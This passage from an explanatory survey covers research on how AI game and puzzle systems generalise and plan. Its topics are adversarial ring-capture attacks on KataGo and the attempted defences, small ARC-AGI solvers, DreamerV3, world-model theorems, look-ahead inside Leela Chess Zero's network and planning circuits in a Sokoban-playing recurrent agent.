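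In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second attacker gets KataGo to form a closed ring of stones around some of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but never does, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

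This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search. More search helped the unpatched KataGo, but slowly. When it ran 4,096 simulations before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the attacker still won 97% of games. At ten million simulations, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker won 72%.

The attacker wins by exploiting one weakness in KataGo. It otherwise plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26.

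People can use the trick too, because it is a plan and not a memorised sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way. The attacking network, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against one of those programs, Leela Zero.

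### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon won only against the weakest settings. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the updated network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations, still by capturing rings.

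Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo against an attacker and then trained the attacker against the updated KataGo, repeating this for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that this design might make large rings hard to judge, so the team trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which uses attention to connect distant parts of the board. The program reached the level of top human players.

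New attackers beat all these systems by capturing rings. The table also includes a result at 65,536 simulations from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
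| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, still more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. However, the defences did not generalise. After each round KataGo could reliably beat the attacker it had just trained against, but a ring of a different size, or with a different shape inside it, was enough to beat it again. To a human player these variations look much the same and are about equally easy to handle.

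Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. KataGo would give away two stones when the rule against repeating an earlier position stopped it from recapturing. The network had trained under that rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, said in a March 2026 interview (Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*) that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the known ring positions correctly because it has trained on many more of them. But he called the underlying research problem "still unsolved". His explanation involves eyes, the empty points enclosed by a group. A group with two real eyes is safe from capture. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself.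 Such loops are rare in self-play, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges the loops. Wu said that people make the same mistake at first but usually understand soon after someone explains it.

These results are strong evidence that KataGo's judgement rests partly on patterns that hold in the games it trained on, rather than on a fully general ability to judge when stones are safe. They are weaker evidence about how it plays in ordinary unfamiliar positions, because the attackers searched specifically for its worst ones. Comparing it with people is also a little unfair, because nobody can freeze a professional and train an opponent against the copy, so people may have blind spots that no one has found. Still, a frozen network can lose the same way indefinitely, whereas a professional would work out what had happened before the next game.

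Results are more mixed when a task changes in ways that were not designed to make the system fail. KataGo's official networks play on the standard 19 by 19 board, but KataGo's *Extra Networks* notes that they start to play nonsensically when the board's sides reach the 30s. An older network that trained only on boards up to 15 by 15 may still play the standard board at a very strong amateur level. A third network lost its ability to evaluate other board sizes after months of extra training on 9 by 9 boards alone.

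Wu gave another example, a famous Go problem from the early 1700s. Its solution depends on a huge group that the opponent could capture immediately but must not. Ordinary KataGo was "basically hopeless" at the problem, but the same training method worked when Wu trained a version that started every game from that position. About halfway through the week of training, this version began to find good moves that he had not seen in human analysis.

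### Small networks that solve puzzles

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well a system picks up new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Since every puzzle has its own rule, practice on old puzzles should be of limited help.

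In 2025 two very small networks did surprisingly well. The first was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence. It has 27 million parameters, compared with many billions in large language models, and it trained on about 1,000 puzzles and no text. It passes information repeatedly between a fast module and a slow one, then feeds its provisional answer back in to refine it over further rounds. Its makers reported a score of about 40% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

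The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the model on puzzles it had kept back. The model scored 32% on the first version of the benchmark and 2% on the harder second version. The foundation then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. The rounds of improvement mattered much more, since adding a single round raised the score by 13 points.

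The model trains on the example pairs of the puzzles it will be tested on, though not on the hidden answers, and it learns a separate label for each puzzle. It cannot attempt a puzzle whose examples were not in its training data. When the foundation removed all puzzles except the test puzzles from training, the score on the public test set fell only from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore came from fitting each test puzzle's own examples rather than from skills carried over from other puzzles.

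The rules allow this, since any solver may study the examples. But gradient descent finds the puzzle's rule during training and stores it in the weights, so the finished network is not working out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the design later that year in *Less is More*. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model is a single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. It stores a current answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the numbers several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. It scored about 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second, ahead of many much larger language models of the time. It also did well on hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but each kind of puzzle needed a separately trained network.

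General-purpose models have since far exceeded these scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached about 90% on the first version in December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% on the second in February 2026. In March 2026 the foundation released a third version, made up of small interactive games in which the player must discover the rules and the aim. The small networks still show how much a narrow system can do with repeated computation and very little data.

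### One set of settings for many tasks

Reinforcement learning methods usually need careful adjustment for each new task. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (2025), used the same settings to learn more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control and the building game Minecraft.

The system first learns a world model, a network that compresses what the agent observes into a short code and predicts how the code and the reward will change after each action. A second network, the policy, is then trained on predicted sequences about 15 steps long instead of on the real game. When the agent acts, the policy chooses each action directly, without search.

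A single set of settings is hard to achieve partly because tasks differ so much in scale. One game may pay rewards of 1 and another rewards of 1,000. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.91, so that neither swamps the learning process.

In Minecraft, DreamerV3 became the first algorithm to collect diamonds without human examples or a hand-designed series of lessons. A player has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and smelt iron before mining a diamond. However, the programmers supplied a reward for each of twelve milestones along the way.

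DreamerV3 can be applied more broadly than AlphaZero because nobody has to give it the rules. But Hafner and colleagues trained a new agent for every task, as DeepMind had done with DQN. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend using world models more ambitiously, to let one system take on new tasks without further training.

### What adapting well implies

There is a mathematical argument that any agent that adapts well enough must have learned something like a world model, even if its designers didn't build one in. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this for causal models, which describe both which things tend to occur together and what would happen if someone changed one of them.

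Suppose an agent scores 1 for correctly guessing whether the ground is wet and 0 otherwise. It rains on 30% of days. The ground is wet on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, so it is wet on 41% of days and the best guess is "dry". If someone then makes it rain by seeding the clouds and tells the agent, the best guess becomes "wet". An agent that knew only how often rain and wet ground occur together could not be sure of this, because the same figures would fit a world in which wet ground causes rain. In that world, seeding the clouds would not change how often the ground is wet, and the best guess would still be "dry".

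An observer can recover the probabilities from the agent's guesses alone. Suppose that with probability *q* someone makes it rain, and otherwise someone covers the ground to keep it dry. The chance of wet ground is 0.9*q*. A perfect agent, told the value of *q*, switches from "dry" to "wet" when this chance passes one half, at *q* = 0.556. Dividing 0.5 by 0.556 gives 0.9. Similar mixtures give the 20% and the 30%. Richens and Everitt's proof applies this method to every variable that affects the outcome, including ones the agent never observes.

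The agent need not be perfect. Let σ stand for a change to the environment, and let δ be the most expected score that the agent ever loses compared with the best possible policy:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta \quad \text{for every } \sigma$$

Then its choices determine an approximate causal model, and for small δ the worst error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ. In the example, an agent that loses at most 0.02 could switch anywhere between *q* = 0.544 and *q* = 0.567, so the observer's estimate of the 0.9 probability would fall between 0.88 and 0.92. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to work out good decisions after such changes.

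The assumptions are demanding. Without retraining, the agent must do well after changes to any relevant variable and after random mixtures of those changes. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, which is true of a forecaster or a classifier but not a Go player. Richens and Everitt expect that the last condition could be dropped, since it mainly simplifies the proof. The result also excludes a few finely balanced environments in which some variable never affects the best choice.

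In 2025 Richens, Everitt and two colleagues extended the idea to agents that do affect their surroundings, in *General Agents Contain World Models*. Here the agent sees the full state of its environment, which has finitely many states and fixed rules, and it can get from any state to any other. It must be good at reaching a wide range of multi-step goals.

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. An observer asks an agent to press the button 100 times and lets it choose between two goals: having the door open at most *k* times, or having it open more than *k* times. A capable agent chooses the second goal when *k* is small and switches to the first when *k* reaches 70, so the switching point reveals the probability. Longer goals allow finer estimates, and the bound on the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the goal's length. The argument fails for goals that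 take only one step, because an agent can succeed at those by knowing which action is best without knowing how likely it is to work.

Both theorems concern information that an observer could extract from the agent's choices. They do not show that the agent contains a separate model or consults one when it acts. A table listing the right decision for every possible change would meet the theorems' conditions too, so they do not establish that an agent reasons. They also do not guarantee that training will produce an agent that adapts this well.

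These results also don't show whether an agent that fails to adapt lacks a model of its environment or has one that it cannot use well enough. KataGo has an exact model, since its search follows the rules of Go and can simulate the consequences of any move. It still loses the ring of stones because it cannot search every line to the end and its network misjudges the positions where the search stops.

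## Look-ahead inside a chess-playing network

A chess network that picks a move in a single forward pass, without tree search, may rely on rules of thumb such as "attack two pieces at once with a knight", or it may compute something about later moves. Researchers have studied this question most closely in Leela Chess Zero, an AlphaZero-style program.

Leela's full engine uses tree search and competes with Stockfish to be the strongest chess program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined only the policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move. A slightly smaller version of this network, playing without search on the website Lichess, reached ratings above 2600 in fast games, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best humans.

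The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, although Sandmann and colleagues put the parameter count at about 95 million. It keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates every list at every layer. Each layer also has 24 attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. The last stage of the network scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that this design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength. The design also lets researchers examine what information the network holds about a particular square.

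### A puzzle in three moves

In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

The first move loses a knight for nothing unless the third move follows. A network that looks ahead should therefore hold some information about the rook's move to h4 while it is choosing the knight's move to g6. A network that relies on rules of thumb might choose the same first move without that information, by following a rule such as "try giving up a knight near the enemy king".

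Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that rules of thumb were unlikely to solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line at least three moves long. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller Leela network, with only 390,000 parameters, gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. They also discarded it if the large network gave any of those moves less than 50%, because a network that fails to solve a puzzle may be looking ahead along some other line. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, so that the third move was predictable in principle. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

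### Tracing the third move

The main experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made hundreds of slightly altered positions by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose one that ruined the winning move according to the large network but hardly changed the small network's output. They then ran the large network on the original puzzle and replaced its activity on one square, at one layer, with the activity from the altered position.

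They measured the damage in log odds. If the network gives the right move a probability *p*, its log odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* is 50%. In layer 10, replacing the activity on the third move's target square, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The corrupted square and the first move's target also matter, because the two positions differ at the corrupted square and the first move's target feeds directly into the move's score. Replacing the activity on even the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

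The important square changes across the layers. In the early layers it is the altered square; in the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land two moves later; and in the late layers it is g6, where the knight is about to land. Information must therefore move from h4 to g6, and Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in layer 12 that often moves it.

An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 links, one for each ordered pair of squares, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the strongest link in this head ran from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting that link to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

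Other heads seem to help compute the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads that follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's. If a rook made the third move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its target square, except back to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the rook's arrival but could no longer use these heads to work out what the rook would attack. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

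Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to read the third move from the network's activity. Its formula copies the way an attention head compares two squares:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>3</sub> are the target squares of the first and third moves, and *h<sub>y</sub>* is the network's list of numbers for square *y*. Training sets the matrices *U* and *V* and the constant *c*. The softmax function turns the scores of all 64 squares into probabilities. On puzzles held back from training, the probe picked the right square 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

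A random network is a fairly weak comparison, though, because a good description of the present position might be enough to guess the third move. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) used a stricter comparison on a different system, an image generator trained to draw its next chess move on a picture of the board. Probes on its internal activity predicted both the opponent's reply and the follow-up better than probes given a description of the board and the correct first move. This suggests that information about future moves is not unique to Leela's design, though it does not show that the image generator uses that information.

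### Longer lines and alternative moves

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play for three moves and did not test whether the network compares several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended their methods to longer puzzles and to positions with two good moves.

A probe could read the fifth move less accurately than the third. Its accuracy for the seventh was low, but still better than on a random network. The seventh move is the player's own fourth, which is a modest depth by the standards of chess programs. In some puzzles, the head in layer 12 that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth.

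How much a future move matters depends heavily on the type of position. The fifth move had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured on the square the player last moved to, and almost none when the fifth move captured on the square the opponent had just moved to. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active when the line ended without one. In three-move puzzles where every move landed on a different square, no single head stood out.

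To test whether the network compares alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines, A and B, where Leela gave each line a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of B's first move made the network more likely to choose A, as expected. Disrupting the square of B's third move often had the same effect. The choice between two moves therefore depends partly on what could follow each, which is closer to a search than anything in the earlier experiments.

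In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network evaluates different candidate moves largely in parallel. They approximated its layers with a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time, and suppressed features to see which ones affected each candidate move. A conventional search program examines positions one after another, but a network with a fixed number of layers has few sequential steps in which to do that.

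### Reasoning or elaborate patterns?

These results meet a minimal definition of look-ahead, which is using information about possible future moves to choose the present one. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. Suppose, for example, that training had produced the rule "a knight sacrifice on g6 is good if a rook can reach h4". A network following this rule would need information from h4 and carry it to g6, and a probe could learn to read the rook's move from that information.

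The network seems more likely to have learned a few reusable operations for following moves, which it applies alongside many simpler rules, than a separate rule for every arrangement of squares. The same head serves puzzles all over the board and handles the fifth move much as it handles the third. The rook and knight heads also appear to compute a move's consequences the same way wherever the piece lands. But nobody has yet described the whole procedure, so the evidence for look-ahead is stronger than the evidence for any particular algorithm.

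The choice of puzzles also limits the conclusions. Jenner and colleagues picked positions that favour look-ahead, and they do not claim that Leela uses it everywhere. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that a network can learn to look ahead, especially as they set the filters without consulting any measurements of its internal activity. However, the filters produced an unusual sample. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece. In the other 17%, the effects were generally much weaker, and the special link in layer 12 mattered less than the rest of its attention head. The strongest evidence therefore concerns a common chess tactic in which a player gives up a piece, lets the opponent take it, and then strikes elsewhere.

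The parts that researchers have found are also specific to chess. The designers built in some of this specificity by giving the network a table of the squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. Training then produced heads that follow the moves of particular pieces. Those heads would be of little use in Go, and Cruz leaves testing them on chess with slightly different rules to future work. Leela may well reason about unfamiliar chess positions, but this evidence doesn't show that it could reason about a new kind of problem.

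### Solutions that the network finds and discards

Even within chess, a network can find the right move and still rank another move higher. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. The researchers traced this ranking to features that put too much weight on defence. A program that reliably looked one move ahead would have played the checkmate.

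Sandmann and colleagues, in a study first posted in August 2025, found that such failures are common in the network that Jenner and colleagues examined. To see which move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the remaining activity to the stage that scores moves. Playing strength rose with depth, but unevenly. In a tournament between these shortened networks, those that stopped in the middle layers were rated around 1,000. The one that stopped at the next-to-last layer reached 1,670, and the full network reached 2,268.

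In many puzzles, the network ranked the right move first in a middle layer but later ranked another move above it. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and found 8,648 of them using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues. In one, Black can sacrifice the queen and force checkmate on the following move. Two layers before the end, the network would have given the sacrifice a probability of 88%. This fell to 31% at the next layer and 6% in the final output, well behind a quiet queen retreat at 37%. Like AlphaZero's, the network also estimates who will win. It gave Black a 1.4% chance in the original position, but 99.8% when Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the position after the sacrifice.

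Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles to test whether look-ahead had failed and the middle layers had found the right move by luck. The third move's target square was again unusually important, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. They also examined puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and still had the right move on top at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the special link in layer 12 knocked the right move off the top in 29.9% of these, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links. Cutting a similar link in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. The network was clearly looking ahead in many forgotten puzzles. Where the right move stayed on top, look-ahead may not have produced it, or information may have travelled by routes that the experiment left open.

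The moves that the network played instead suggest what went wrong. The right move began a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network replaced it with a quiet move in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, and they measured it with the hand-written evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish. For a term *c*, such as the safety of one's own king, they calculated the average change that a layer's move probabilities would bring about:

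$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\left[c(s_m) - c(s)\right]$$

Here π(*m*) is the probability of move *m*, *s* is the present position and *s<sub>m</sub>* is the position after the move. Suppose one move improves king safety by 0.2 and another worsens it by 0.4. If one layer gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%, the average change is 0.02. If the next layer shifts to 90% and 10%, the average rises to 0.14. Over thousands of positions from ordinary games, the late layers shifted probability towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and away from attacking moves.

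Sandmann and colleagues then tried to counteract this shift. They calculated which change in the network's activity would most strengthen its tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activity at the next-to-last layer in the opposite direction. They chose the strength of the push using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

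This is good evidence that a preference for safe play helps to suppress the right move. But on the set of 10,000, the push also let the network solve about a third of the puzzles it had never solved at any layer. Winning moves in puzzles are usually aggressive, so any push towards aggression will tend to help. Sandmann and colleagues found that this accounts for part of the effect, but that three of their four safety-related terms worked better than their association with captures, checks and sacrifices would predict. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but tested the cause in only one.

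Training did not reward the network for discarding these solutions. Leela's policy learns to match the results of a tree search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles to see which moves the policy would have been trained to prefer. The search favoured the right move in 99.4% of them. Such positions probably never came up in training, while the preference for safety worked well in the positions that did. The last layer also usually improves the network's play. On puzzles that the full network solves, stopping one layer early gives the right first move only 76.7% of the time.

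The finished engine rarely has this problem, because its search can override the network's choice of move. The table shows how often the engine finds the right first move in forgotten puzzles when it uses move probabilities from the final layer or from the layer before it.

| Positions searched | Final layer | Next-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real search) | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
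| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Leela's network can therefore compute the right move and still play a wrong one, so the discovery of look-ahead inside it is not enough to predict how it will play. The preference for safe play is a tendency in the network's move probabilities that usually helped it to match the search, not a goal of Leela's own. No experiment has shown Leela pursuing safety by different means in different circumstances.

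## Planning inside a puzzle-solving network

Nobody has yet described the whole procedure by which Leela looks ahead, but researchers have come closer with a much smaller network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player moves one square at a time around a grid with walls and has to push every box onto a target. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner can never move again because the player cannot get behind it. If the corner is not a target, the level is lost. Other mistakes take longer to show. For example, a box pushed onto a target at the mouth of a corridor may block the player from reaching another box further in.

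Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind introduced the network, called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. It is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory from one step to the next, and the memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square. To update a square, a layer mainly combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using small grids of learned weights called kernels. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, then converts the result into a probability for each of the four directions.

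Guez and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10 by 10 board. The agent received a reward for putting a box on a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for each step. The researchers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure.

The trained agent solved 99% of new levels of the easiest grade. When the researchers raised the number of boxes to seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%. Making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level gave the network more computation on the same position and improved its results on harder levels by about 5%. Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour of this kind. But a large collection of rules of thumb might behave in much the same way, so later researchers looked inside the network.

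### Three conditions for planning

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning. An agent must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. This definition doesn't require a separate model of the environment, so a DRC agent could meet it.

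To find out whether the agent forms plans, Bush and colleagues trained probes on its memory. For each square, one probe predicted which direction the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. The researchers graded the probes with F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted events that happen with the share of actual events that were predicted, and have a maximum of 1. Using only the 32 numbers for a single square in the second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions, and the probe for the agent's own steps scored about 0.82. A box probe given the raw board instead, including the eight neighbouring squares, scored only 0.40 to 0.42. When combined for the whole board, the predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

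The main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is that it revises them. In one level, it first planned to push a box along a short route into a corridor, where the box would have blocked its way to another box. After a few more rounds of computation, it planned a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another, it planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected the one that had an alternative. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the first step, the agent found a way around it. It was less reliable when they removed a wall, and sometimes kept to the old route even though a shorter one had opened. These are selected examples from hand-made levels, so they do not show how often such revisions happen.

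A more systematic test used levels with one box and target at the mouth of a corridor and another pair at the far end. The obvious first push blocks the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra thinking time. It needed two extra thinking steps to do so when the corridor was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen. This fits a plan that grows backwards from the far end and must reach the mouth before the agent can rule out the obvious push.

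Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, doubt that this is search. They define search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They could not find a value for each plan in the network, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in this sense. It may instead keep repairing a single plan. The revisions that Bush and colleagues saw are consistent with both search and repair. Their second condition is easier to meet, since dropping a route because it leads to a dead end counts as judging it by its consequences.

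Interventions gave the clearest results on whether plans guide behaviour. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then used the directions that the probes had learned to change the network's memory so that it represented the longer route. In the third layer, this made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of levels and push the box along the long route in 80.6%. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively. The box intervention worked less well in the first layer, where it succeeded in 56.2% of levels, compared with 31.5% for random directions.

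Those levels were simple. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried in 2024 to change the direction of single pushes, and succeeded in 49.3% of cases on average. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. Attempts tended to fail when the change would have left a box stuck. The network also often returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped interfering.

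### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They could read the plan without probes because individual channels store future moves. A high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. The network has 59 of these path channels, which cover box movements, agent movements, or several directions at once. The other 37 channels mark features such as targets, hold the very next move, or have no clear meaning. Some path channels store moves up to about ten steps ahead and others store moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two different pushes from the same square, one for now and one for later.

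A small level, much simpler than the real ones, shows how the parts work together.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | box | floor | floor |
| **Row 2** | floor | wall | wall |
| **Row 3** | floor | floor | target |

Suppose the agent can stand on open floor above and to the left of this area, and there are walls to the right and below. The solution is to push the box down twice and then right twice. If the agent pushed it right twice first, the box would have walls to its right and below it and could never move again.

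The network first applies kernels to the board that activate initial moves near boxes and targets. On the box's square, they activate both "down" and "right". On the square to the left of the target, they activate "right", because pushing a box right from there would put it on the target.

Other kernels extend these moves into paths. A box that the agent pushes down lands one square lower, so a kernel in the "down" channel passes activity from each square to the one below. In this level, "down" spreads from row 1 to row 2 in the first column, while "right" spreads along the top row. Some kernels extend paths backwards from targets, so "right" also spreads from column 2 to column 1 in the bottom row. Others make turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These are weaker than the kernels that extend paths in a straight line, so a path tends to turn only when it can't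 continue straight. The path going down from the box soon meets the path coming back from the target.

The path along the top row runs into a wall. Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels, and the same kernels that extend paths carry these numbers back along the path. This weakens "right" in column 2 and then on the box's square.

At the same time, each short-term path channel strengthens itself on every square and subtracts from the channels for other directions. Suppose that "down" stands at 0.6 on the box's square and "right" at 0.4, and that each round multiplies a channel's number by 1.5 and then subtracts half of the other's previous number. (The real weights are different.) The two numbers become 0.7 and 0.3, then 0.9 and 0.1, and in the following round "right" drops below zero, leaving only "down". The agent must stand above the box to push it down, so further channels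 turn the box's route into a route for the agent and pick out the agent's next step.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these parts by interfering with them. When they made the negative numbers at a wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. In cases from 512 levels, the same change kept a path from fading 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% of the time in short-term channels, where competition also weakens paths. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels that link "down" and "right" left both routes active.

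To find where the network stores its plan, researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from a single view of the board. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing it to a random 37 of them lowered the rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 non-path channels. The path channels therefore hold much more of the information that the network has to carry from one step to the next. The non-path channels may still be essential, because this test let them recompute their contents at each step.

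The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action, testing the edits on 10,000 moves from standard levels. The table compares the edits' success rates with those of the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
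| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| 2024 probe for box movements | 82.5% |
| 2024 probe for agent movements | 20.7% |

The top figure is the least informative about planning, because almost any network would change its move if someone edited the last stage before the output. The result for box path channels is better evidence of planning. The agent path channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

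This mechanism also helps explain why extra thinking time is useful. Each application of a kernel can extend a path by only one square, so a long plan takes many rounds. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that levels with longer solutions benefited more. On levels that the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

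Even without forced pauses, the agent often walks in a circle near the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles, and its plans improve faster while it is circling than at other times. The circling does seem to serve a purpose, but Taufeeque and colleagues' conclusion that most of it is deliberate may be too strong. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a circle did poorly, and training could have rewarded hesitation without giving the network any representation of needing more time.

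### Does the network compare whole plans?

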